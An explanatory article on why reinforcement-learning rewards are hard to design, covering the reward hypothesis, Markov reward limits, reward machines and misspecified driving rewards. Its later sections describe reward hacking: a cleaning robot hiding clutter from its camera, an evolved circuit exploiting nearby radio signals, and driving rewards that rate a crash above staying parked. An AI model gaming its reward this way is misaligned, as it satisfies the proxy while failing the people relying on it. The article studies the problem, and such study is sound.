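# Why it is hard to design a reward signal for reinforcement learning

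## What is a reward signal, and what does it have to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, without being shown the right action. Each time the program acts, its surroundings change and it receives a single number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total reward in the long run. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists Go, chess, poker, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's larger successes.

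The reward signal is a number that the program receives at every step. The designer specifies what the program should achieve by deciding how to compute this number, which is difficult for three reasons. Some goals are hard to express as one number per step. A reward that does express the goal may be nonzero so rarely that learning stalls. And if the designer adds rewards for subgoals to get learning going, the program may collect those rewards without ever reaching the goal.

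Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers never have to design a reward, because they work on established benchmarks that already include one. Roy adds that in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure already exists.

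### The vocabulary, in one small task

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a standard test environment in which a wall with a locked door splits a grid of cells in two. The learner starts on the side with the key and has to pick it up, open the door and get to the exit on the other side. The grid comes in sizes from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16 cells.

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it cannot change at will is the *environment*. The environment includes the walls, the key, the door, and the code that computes the reward. That code may run on the same computer as the agent, but it is part of the environment because it defines the task. Designing a reward signal means building the part of the environment that computes the reward. In the grid, this takes a line or two of code to check after each action whether the agent is on the exit. A robot in a real building would need a sensor, and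 it would get a reward for anything that triggers the sensor.

A *state*, written $s$, describes the situation at one step. Here it consists of the agent's cell, the direction the agent faces, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The state must include whatever part of the past still matters. The agent's cell alone is not enough, because operating the door has different results with and without the key. An *action*, $a$, is one of five moves: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, or operate the door. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained policy might give each action a probability of one fifth in every state, while under a good policy the agent picks up the key whenever it faces it.

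Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

Let the reward be 1 for the action that takes the agent onto the exit and 0 for every other action, and let the attempt end at the exit or after 200 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, each one shrunk according to its delay by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

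$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the quickest route takes 20 actions, the single reward comes with the twentieth action and is discounted 19 times, so the return is $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83. An agent that wanders and gets out on its hundredth action has a return of about 0.37, and one that never gets out has a return of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, both escapes would have a return of exactly 1 and the agent would have no incentive to escape sooner, so the discount factor helps to define the goal.

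*Door Key* encourages speed in a different way, by giving a smaller reward for slower success. A successful agent receives 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit it has used, and a failed one receives 0.

The *value function* is the expected return from a given state onwards if the agent follows a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

Many learning algorithms use the consistency rule that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that follows. The figures below are for the quickest route, where the agent picks up the key on the sixth action and opens the door on the twelfth.

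| Moment | Actions still needed | Reward just received | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | none yet | 0.83 |
| Key picked up | 14 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Door opened | 8 | 0 | 0.93 |
| One step from the exit | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| On the exit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value of a state depends on the policy the agent follows. Under a policy that only turns left, every state in the grid has a value of 0, even the one next to the exit.

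### What the designer wants, what the agent receives, what the agent estimates

The table shows why reward and value need separate names. Picking up the key earns no reward, but holding it is worth 0.88 to an agent that knows the way, because the exit is now fourteen actions away. The designer supplies the reward, and the agent has to learn the values from experience. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the same distinction between terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. The exit is a terminal goal and the key is an instrumental one. In that paper, the reward function expresses only terminal goals.

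The designer's objective is distinct from the reward that the agent maximises. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which does the maximising, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. Designers usually do observe more. In *Door Key*, for example, the agent sees an area of seven by seven cells, while the person who wrote the task knows the whole grid. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the designer's real preferences among outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy reward that the agent optimises, which only approximates those preferences.

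The reward can easily fail to match what the designer wants, even in the grid. Suppose the designer would also like the agent to close the door behind it. Turning round, closing the door and turning back takes five extra actions, which lowers the return from 0.83 to 0.79. The agent gets a higher return by leaving the door open, because the reward has no term for the door and the discount factor reduces the return with every extra step.

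*RDA* (2026) puts these pieces into one formula. The designer has an instruction $I$, which for *Door Key* reads "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". A learning algorithm $L$ takes the environment $E$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A score $S$ measures how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The best reward function is the one whose learnt policy scores highest:

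$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

The score applies to the policy that the algorithm learns, which may not be the best policy under $R$. A reward function can therefore score badly in two ways. The policy with the highest return may be one the designer does not want, or it may be the right policy but the algorithm never finds it.

### Two demands

A reward signal has two jobs. It has to define the goal, so that an agent that earns a high return has done what the designer wanted, and it has to measure progress, so that an agent that is still bad at the task can learn what to change. Roy includes both in the central question of his thesis, where he looks for a reward function that lets the agent learn efficiently and aligns its behaviour with the designer's objectives.

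If we again leave the door out of the wish list, a reward of 1 at the exit does the first job well. The agent's return is zero unless it escapes, whatever it does with the key or the door, and the return is higher the sooner it escapes.

It does the second job badly. An agent that finds the key, opens the door, crosses the far room and runs out of time one cell short of the exit gets a return of 0. So does an agent that spends all 200 steps turning left. An algorithm that compares the two attempts has no basis for preferring the first, although that agent nearly solved the task. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the agent in *Door Key* gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. The Farama Foundation warns that this sparse reward, which is zero for nearly everything the agent does at first, makes the task difficult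 for classical algorithms.

A more accurate reward is not always more helpful for learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this for language models trained on the scores of a reward model, a second network that rates their answers. Accuracy is how well those scores agree with the true reward, but learning also depends on how much the scores vary across the answers that a particular language model produces. If they vary little, small changes to the policy hardly change the expected score, and learning by small improvements slows down. With a perfectly accurate reward model, the true reward can therefore improve arbitrarily slowly, and more slowly than with a fairly inaccurate one.

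The same paper points out that one reward model can yield high variance for one language model and low variance for another. Similarly, in the grid, a beginner at the usual starting point gets 0 on practically every attempt. If the same beginner starts in front of an open door, two steps from the exit, some attempts will earn a reward and others will not, so the algorithm can compare them, even though the reward function is unchanged. Whether a signal assesses progress depends on what the agent can already do, and a designer cannot determine this from the reward function alone.

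### A reward function as a ranking

The first demand is easier to check, because a reward function and a discount factor together rank trajectories. According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025), of two trajectories from the same start, the one with the greater return ranks higher. When the environment or the policy involves chance, expected return ranks gambles, such as policies, which are treated as probability distributions over trajectories. Knox and colleagues describe expected return as a performance metric that ranks all policies, and remark that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

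The designer also has a ranking, or can produce one when asked which of two attempts was better. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks gambles in the same order as the people concerned do.

Gambles matter in this definition because a reward can order every single trajectory correctly and still order gambles between them wrongly. Knox and Muslimani and colleagues use the same example from driving. A successful drive has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Most people would agree with that order. A policy that drives successfully nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked. Knox marks this as a mismatch with the human order, which seems right, since nobody wants a car that crashes on one trip in ten. With these numbers, driving has a higher expected return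 than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, a threshold the designer probably didn't have in mind when choosing −50.

In the grid, two rewards can similarly agree on single runs but disagree on policies with random outcomes. Knox recommends choosing rewards so that a person can interpret the return. One of his examples is a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, which makes the return minus the time taken and the expected return minus the average time. Among trajectories that reach the exit, this gives the same order as a reward of 1 at the exit with $\gamma = 0.99$, since both rank quicker escapes higher, so comparing single runs would not reveal the difference between them. Suppose one policy always takes 60 steps, and another takes 20 or 110 with equal chance, for an average of 65. With −1 per step and no discounting, the steady policy has the higher expected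 return, −60 against −65. With the discounted exit reward it has the lower one, 0.55 against 0.58, because discounting penalises each further step of delay less than the one before. A designer who cares about average time should therefore use the reward of −1 per step.

Since only the order of returns counts, the size of the rewards is partly arbitrary. A reward of 100 at the exit instead of 1 multiplies every return by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged, though it may affect how smoothly a particular algorithm runs. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking. Knox notes that this is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, and in the grid they don't. With an extra 0.02 per step, the 20-step escape has a return of 1.19, less than the 1.73 an agent gets by idling until the time limit.

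Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of rankings into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories or gambles, the reward function orders the same pairs by expected return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they conflict. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It is practical because it can be computed from a set of human judgements, without knowing the "true" reward function.

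Consider four attempts at the running task: an escape in 20 steps, an escape in 100, an attempt that opens the door but runs out of time, and 200 left turns. A designer who gives credit for partial progress ranks them in that order. The exit reward agrees on five of the six pairs and ties the last two attempts, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, about 0.91. A stricter designer, who regards every failure as equally bad, also ties the last two, and the coefficient rises to a perfect 1. The reward is the same in both cases, and a beginner that has never reached the exit still has only zeros to learn from.

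## Can every goal be expressed as a single number at each step?

The reward at the exit suits a designer who cares only about a quick escape. A designer with more complicated goals would need a different reward, and researchers usually assume that one exists. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated this assumption in 2004, and researchers now call it the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* quotes a version in which everything "we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

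Expressing a goal as a reward at each step assumes that a single number, or scalar, can capture everything the designer cares about, that the value of a trajectory is the sum of the numbers received along it, and that when the outcome is uncertain, the agent should maximize the average of that sum. A goal can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate another. Suppose a designer wants the agent to visit a room exactly twice. One number can score each finished trajectory, but no fixed reward per visit adds up to the right score, because a reward that makes two visits better than one also makes three better than two.

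### What counts as a goal

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that the field uses "goal" both for maximising return and for ordinary accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. If "goal" just means maximising return, the hypothesis is true by definition.

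The answer is also trivially yes if a goal is one particular way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do in that state, and −1 otherwise. The designer of *Door Key* could reward the agent for following the quickest route, but to do that the designer must already have solved the task. This reward also ranks all the other policies by how often they agree with the desired one, which may have little to do with how good they are.

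In a complicated environment, a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore set a stricter test, much like Knox's perfect alignment, in which the reward must rank all policies as the designer would.

### From preferences to one number

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences among gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* applies their theory to gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The theory has four axioms:

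- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise.

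Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose average value ranks all gambles in order of preference. The continuity axiom provides a way to measure $u$. For example, the designer can assign a utility of 1 to an escape in 20 steps and 0 to a failure. If the designer is indifferent between a certain escape in 100 steps and a gamble with a 60% chance of the 20-step escape and a 40% chance of failure, the 100-step escape has a utility of 0.6.

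This accounts for the single number and the average, but utility is assigned to a whole history rather than to individual steps. A crude way to divide it up is to give the agent a reward after each step equal to the utility of the history so far minus the utility of the history one step earlier. These rewards add up to the utility of the finished history. However, each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* warns that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

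To get one, the paper adds a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Take two gambles A and B and put the same transition $t$ (one observation and one action) in front of both. The designer's preference between them may shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it must not change in any other way. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

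The axiom itself makes no mention of utility. It requires the designer to be indifferent between two mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

When $\gamma(t) = 1$, each side is a fair coin flip between A and B, with $t$ placed before A on one side and before B on the other. The designer must be indifferent to whether $t$ delays A or B.

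The reward now follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the transition $t$ alone. The utility equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for any history $h$. Applying it again to $h$, and to whatever remains after that, gives a discounted sum of rewards. The paper proves that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. The discount can differ from one transition to another, which lets the same theorem cover tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely. With a single constant discount factor, the conditions are tighter. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly finds that Markov preferences may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards, and that a plain sum is enough only under a further axiom of additivity.

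### Which goals break which axiom

Completeness fails when a designer has no view about how two outcomes compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable in this way. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, so it ranks the two or treats them as equal even when the designer has no view.

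Limits on side effects violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the expected number of scratches is at most 0.1 a day. A slow driving style averages 5 trips and no scratches a day, and a fast one averages 10 trips and 0.2 scratches, so the company prefers the slow style. If a coin flip decides each morning whether the taxi leaves the garage, the slow style averages 2.5 trips, and the fast style averages 5 trips and 0.1 scratches. The company now prefers the fast style because it is within the limit. Mixing each style with the same third option, staying in the garage, has reversed the company's preference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* constructs a similar reversal from four short histories and cites a 2020 proof by Csaba Szepesvári that a single reward generally cannot reproduce this kind of constraint.

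A strict priority breaks continuity. If the company regards any chance of a scratch as worse than any loss of trips, it will prefer a scratch-free day of 5 trips to a gamble between a scratch-free day of 10 trips and a day with a scratch, however small the chance of the scratch. It will prefer the gamble only when that chance is zero, so no probability makes the two options equally good.

A goal that includes aversion to risk may also be impossible to express as a reward at each step. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. This better policy depends on the first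 number. Every Markov reward has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so if the state leaves out the first number, no Markov reward can make this policy the only best one.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes this failure to the fifth axiom and notes that a larger state would fix it. That is right for this policy, but a penalty on variance also violates the independence axiom. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1. If each is replaced by a 50% chance of that total and a 50% chance of 0, the scores become −2 and −0.25, so the order reverses. A larger state can therefore make the right policy optimal without reproducing the designer's whole ranking.

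In one well-known counterexample, the designer distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so the distinction breaks none of the axioms but conflicts with the paper's initial assumption that preferences between policies come from the histories they produce.

### Two states and four policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some goals have no Markov reward at all, using an environment small enough to check by hand. Let two states, X and Y, alternate whatever the agent does, beginning with X. In each state the agent can go left or right. There are four policies that always do the same thing in the same state: left in both, right in both, left in X and right in Y, or right in X and left in Y. The designer accepts the two policies that take the same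 action in both states and rejects the other two. (Abel and colleagues accept the two policies with different actions. Swapping the names of the actions in Y turns their example into this one.)

If the agent does $a$ in X and $b$ in Y, its return is

$$r(X,a) + \gamma\,r(Y,b) + \gamma^2 r(X,a) + \gamma^3 r(Y,b) + \dots = \underbrace{\frac{r(X,a)}{1-\gamma^2}}_{f(a)} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma\,r(Y,b)}{1-\gamma^2}}_{g(b)}$$

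One part depends only on the action in X and the other only on the action in Y. Writing L for left and R for right, add up the returns of the two accepted policies and then those of the two rejected ones:

$$\big[f(L)+g(L)\big] + \big[f(R)+g(R)\big] = \big[f(L)+g(R)\big] + \big[f(R)+g(L)\big]$$

Both sides contain the same four terms, so they are equal. But if each accepted policy had a higher return than each rejected one, the left side would be larger. This contradiction arises for any rewards and any discount factor below 1. For example, rewarding the agent for going left in both states gives one accepted policy the highest return and the other the lowest.

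The goal breaks the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, earlier events can change how much better one continuation is than another, but not which one is better. Here the designer wants the agent to go the same direction in Y as it did in X, so which continuation is better depends on what the agent did in X.

Abel and colleagues give another simple goal that no Markov reward can express: "always move the same direction" in a grid. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether a Markov reward could express each set, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

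Some goals become expressible if the designer no longer requires the accepted policies to be equally good. In the two-state environment, suppose the designer rejects only the policy that goes right in both states. No reward makes the other three policies equally good and the rejected one worse, but a higher reward for left than for right makes all three better than the rejected one. If the designer instead wants the same action in both states, no reward meets even this weaker standard, because the proof rules out any reward that makes both accepted policies better than both rejected ones.

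### Giving the reward a memory

Adding the agent's last action to the state solves this problem. The designer can now give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its last action and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. Going left every time and going right every time both have a return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Alternating has a return of 0. The reward is Markov in the new state because that state includes the only part of the past that the reward depends on.

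Including the last action in the state makes the problem larger. The two states become five: the starting state, plus X and Y each with left or right as the last action. The agent must also observe its last action, or it can't tell these states apart. In *Door Key*, which has five actions, remembering the last action multiplies the number of states by about 5, and remembering the last three multiplies it by about 125. An algorithm that estimates a separate value for each state needs correspondingly more experience. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

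A designer can save space by storing only the parts of the history that affect the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a way to do this in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule for which rewards apply in each state. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to another state, in which arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains that the same step in the environment can therefore earn different rewards, depending on the machine's state.

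Suppose the agent in *Door Key* must inspect the far corner before it leaves. The environment's state doesn't record whether the agent has been there, but a machine with two working states can record it and reward the exit only after the inspection. The reward is Markov in the combined state of the environment and the machine, so standard algorithms can work on the enlarged problem. The combined state has at most twice as many values as the environment's state alone. The designer has to supply a detector for each event, here a test of whether the agent is in the corner, and the agent needs access to the machine's current state.

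Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine, which has finite memory, can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. A machine with enough states can count the agent's visits to an environment state up to a fixed limit, but it can't keep a count that has no upper bound.

Memory also explains one of Skalse and Abate's results, which concerns risk aversion. A risk-averse designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by maximising the average of a concave function of the payoff, one that rises more and more slowly. Skalse and Abate asked whether the return of another Markov reward could equal such a function of the original return. They proved that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories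 in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out every standard model of risk aversion, because those models need a function whose slope changes.

Suppose the goal is to maximize the square root of the total reward, without discounting. With one reward of 1, the square root is 1, and with two it is 1.41. The second reward adds only 0.41, so the reward for the same event has to depend on how much the agent has already collected. The designer can give rewards equal to these differences if the state includes the running total. Skalse and Abate themselves mention an exception for environments where the state reveals the whole path so far. They give it little weight because constructing the reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the result would not carry over to another one.

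### Goals that memory does not repair

Adding memory to the state helps less when a designer has several measures of success and combines them by some method other than adding. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several reward functions, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. The theorem holds in any environment of the standard kind, so it still applies after the designer adds memory.

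The theorem excludes some ordinary rules. A designer might put safety strictly first and use speed only to break ties, judge a policy by its lowest score on any measure, count how many targets it meets, or maximise one measure once another has reached a minimum. None of these rules can be expressed as a single number at each step except in degenerate cases, such as when one measure is always the lowest and so decides the worst score by itself. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

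Their third class, modal goals, concerns what the agent *could* do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not return, so its compliance can't be judged from the sequence of states it visits. In a grid with a known map, the designer can list the cells from which there is no way back and penalise entering them, but the same penalties would be wrong on a different map. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a particular environment, but that no ordinary reward can express one in all environments unless the task doesn't depend on the environment. They consider this a serious limitation, because the purpose of reinforcement learning is largely to pursue goals in environments the designer has not mapped.

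An abstract based on the same three classes of task is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without calling it true or false. Their mathematics is compatible, but they disagree about which preferences count as goals. For example, a rule that puts safety strictly first violates the continuity axiom. One can conclude that the rule is irrational or that the axiom is too strong, and this can't be settled by proof. Either way, a designer who keeps the rule won't find a single Markov reward that ranks policies as the rule does. Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that can learn some tasks in each of the three classes.

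### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence, serve the maximisation of reward. Sutton, a co-author, had earlier addressed whether rewards can describe goals, but this hypothesis is about whether pursuing a reward can produce intelligence. Course slides from McGill University illustrate it with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier work had treated the shape of the stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaGo developed all of these skills while pursuing the single objective of winning as many games as possible.

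In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a game such as Go may have one clear objective, but argue that agents in less restricted settings have to balance several, and that a single number handles this badly. Silver and colleagues wrote earlier that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and economy. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4, while at least one of the other two gets 5 or more.

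If only averages matter, a defender of scalar reward could rightly answer that tossing a coin between the two extremes is better than (4, 4), because it gives an average of (5, 5). But a passenger may want every trip to be reasonably fast and reasonably economical, and each coin toss gives a trip at one extreme. A reward that expresses this wish would have to score each trip as a whole, which again requires memory.

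The two groups also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues say that solutions to specialised problems, including problems with several objectives, don't usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but the reverse is not true. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds that vector rewards can express more, but only by breaking at least one of the axioms. An agent can't use a vector of rewards to choose what to do without a rule for comparing vectors, and if that rule satisfies all five axioms, a single Markov reward could replace the vector and the rule.

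Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on the axioms. An agent that receives speed and economy as separate numbers can learn about both, and can change its behaviour quickly if the designer later changes their relative importance. An agent that has only seen their sum can't tell how much each contributed. They add that relying on a single number increases the risk of unsafe behaviour. Their argument from biology is weaker. They say pain and hunger can't share one signal because an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours. However, a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is.

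TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects to *Reward is enough* on other grounds, saying its claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless and has too little specific evidence. The AlphaGo example shows that one reward can produce several skills in one game, but not whether a comparable reward exists for general intelligence or who would write it.

Both hypotheses are still taught. Abel and Herrmann (2025) present them together in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Abel co-authored both the two-state proof and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax.

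### A reward can exist without being easy to find

Most of these results concern whether a suitable reward exists, but Abel and colleagues also designed an algorithm to construct one. Its input is a complete description of the environment and a set of acceptable policies. It calculates how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. Then it looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put the altered ones below them by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of its input.

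That is a strong result, but designers rarely have the input it requires. They would need to know exactly how the environment responds to every action, which is often what the agent is there to learn. They also can't rely on reusing a reward from another environment, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Designers must also specify which policies are acceptable. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are about $10^{70}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, far too many to check one by one.

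*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* offers another algorithm, which constructs the reward from preferences that satisfy the five axioms. Such preferences can be hard to get from people. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people regularly depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. The paper replies that a person's behaviour in pursuit of a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't help a designer whose own answers are inconsistent. Even a designer with clear priorities has to assign numbers to small harms, and Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and colleagues that it is hard to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

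Abel and colleagues compared a constructed reward with a conventional one in a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The conventional reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. When the agent tries to move, there is a 35% chance that it slips sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, in which an agent next to the fire never steps along it and makes progress only by slipping. Over 50 runs with the constructed reward, a standard algorithm soon learnt one of these policies. With the conventional reward, it came close but settled on slightly different behaviour. The conventional reward therefore did not capture what they wanted, although a suitable reward existed. They could calculate it because they had a full model of the grid and already knew which two policies they wanted.

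## Why do rewards that look right favour the wrong behaviour?

Most designers cannot calculate a reward as Abel and colleagues did, so they write a formula that seems sensible, usually rewarding a measurable proxy for what they want, and let an algorithm maximise it.

A person cleaning a house knows without being told to be quiet near a sleeping baby and to leave the papers on the desk alone. The designer of a cleaning robot has to turn every such consideration into a measurement and decide how much weight to give it. The designer won't think of every situation in advance, and the robot will have no sensor for some outcomes. If the reward depends on a camera that checks the floor for clutter, the robot gets the same reward for pushing everything under the bed as for putting it away.

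### Turning good driving into a formula

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a reward for autonomous driving might need: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Stakeholders include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and their priorities differ by region. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), good driving also depends on the weather and the surroundings.

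Even one attribute, such as progress, can be hard to define. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route the car has covered. By this measure, a service that always drops its passengers off halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, since both average 0.5. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes. A better measure would reflect how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, but the car usually can't observe that. Someone on the way to a drugstore may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

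No sensor measures the passengers' experience. A driver who brakes late can frighten a passenger even when the car is never in danger. The designer could survey passengers after each ride, but people report their own feelings unreliably and may find the questions a nuisance. Whether they use the service again might be a better guide, though that is a proxy too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the same problem in video recommendation. Users' well-being is hard to measure, so engineers rely on clicks or viewing time. The paper cites research suggesting that YouTube's emphasis on viewing time harmed user satisfaction.

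The designer then has to combine the attributes, usually by adding them with weights. Breaking the law can mean losing money or spending time in court or prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between these. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, which makes this easier for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A price for frightening a passenger is harder to find. A sum may also be the wrong form, for instance if success means arriving without a collision.

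If the designer leaves an attribute out, the reward doesn't account for it. For example, a reward for progress with no term for comfort permits harsh acceleration. Counting something twice also causes trouble. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both penalise damage to the car, but the designer can't just delete one, because only the first covers injured people and only the second covers ordinary wear.

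Conditions that the designer did not foresee are the hardest to deal with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator. Instead, it evolved a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers. A designer who had foreseen this could have put the circuit in a shielded box, but few people would foresee it.

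### A crashed drive and a parked car

Knox and colleagues evaluated published rewards for driving. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study. Nine of the ten left out some detail of the task, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a drive, so the researchers wrote to the authors to get it.

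Knox and colleagues' main test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

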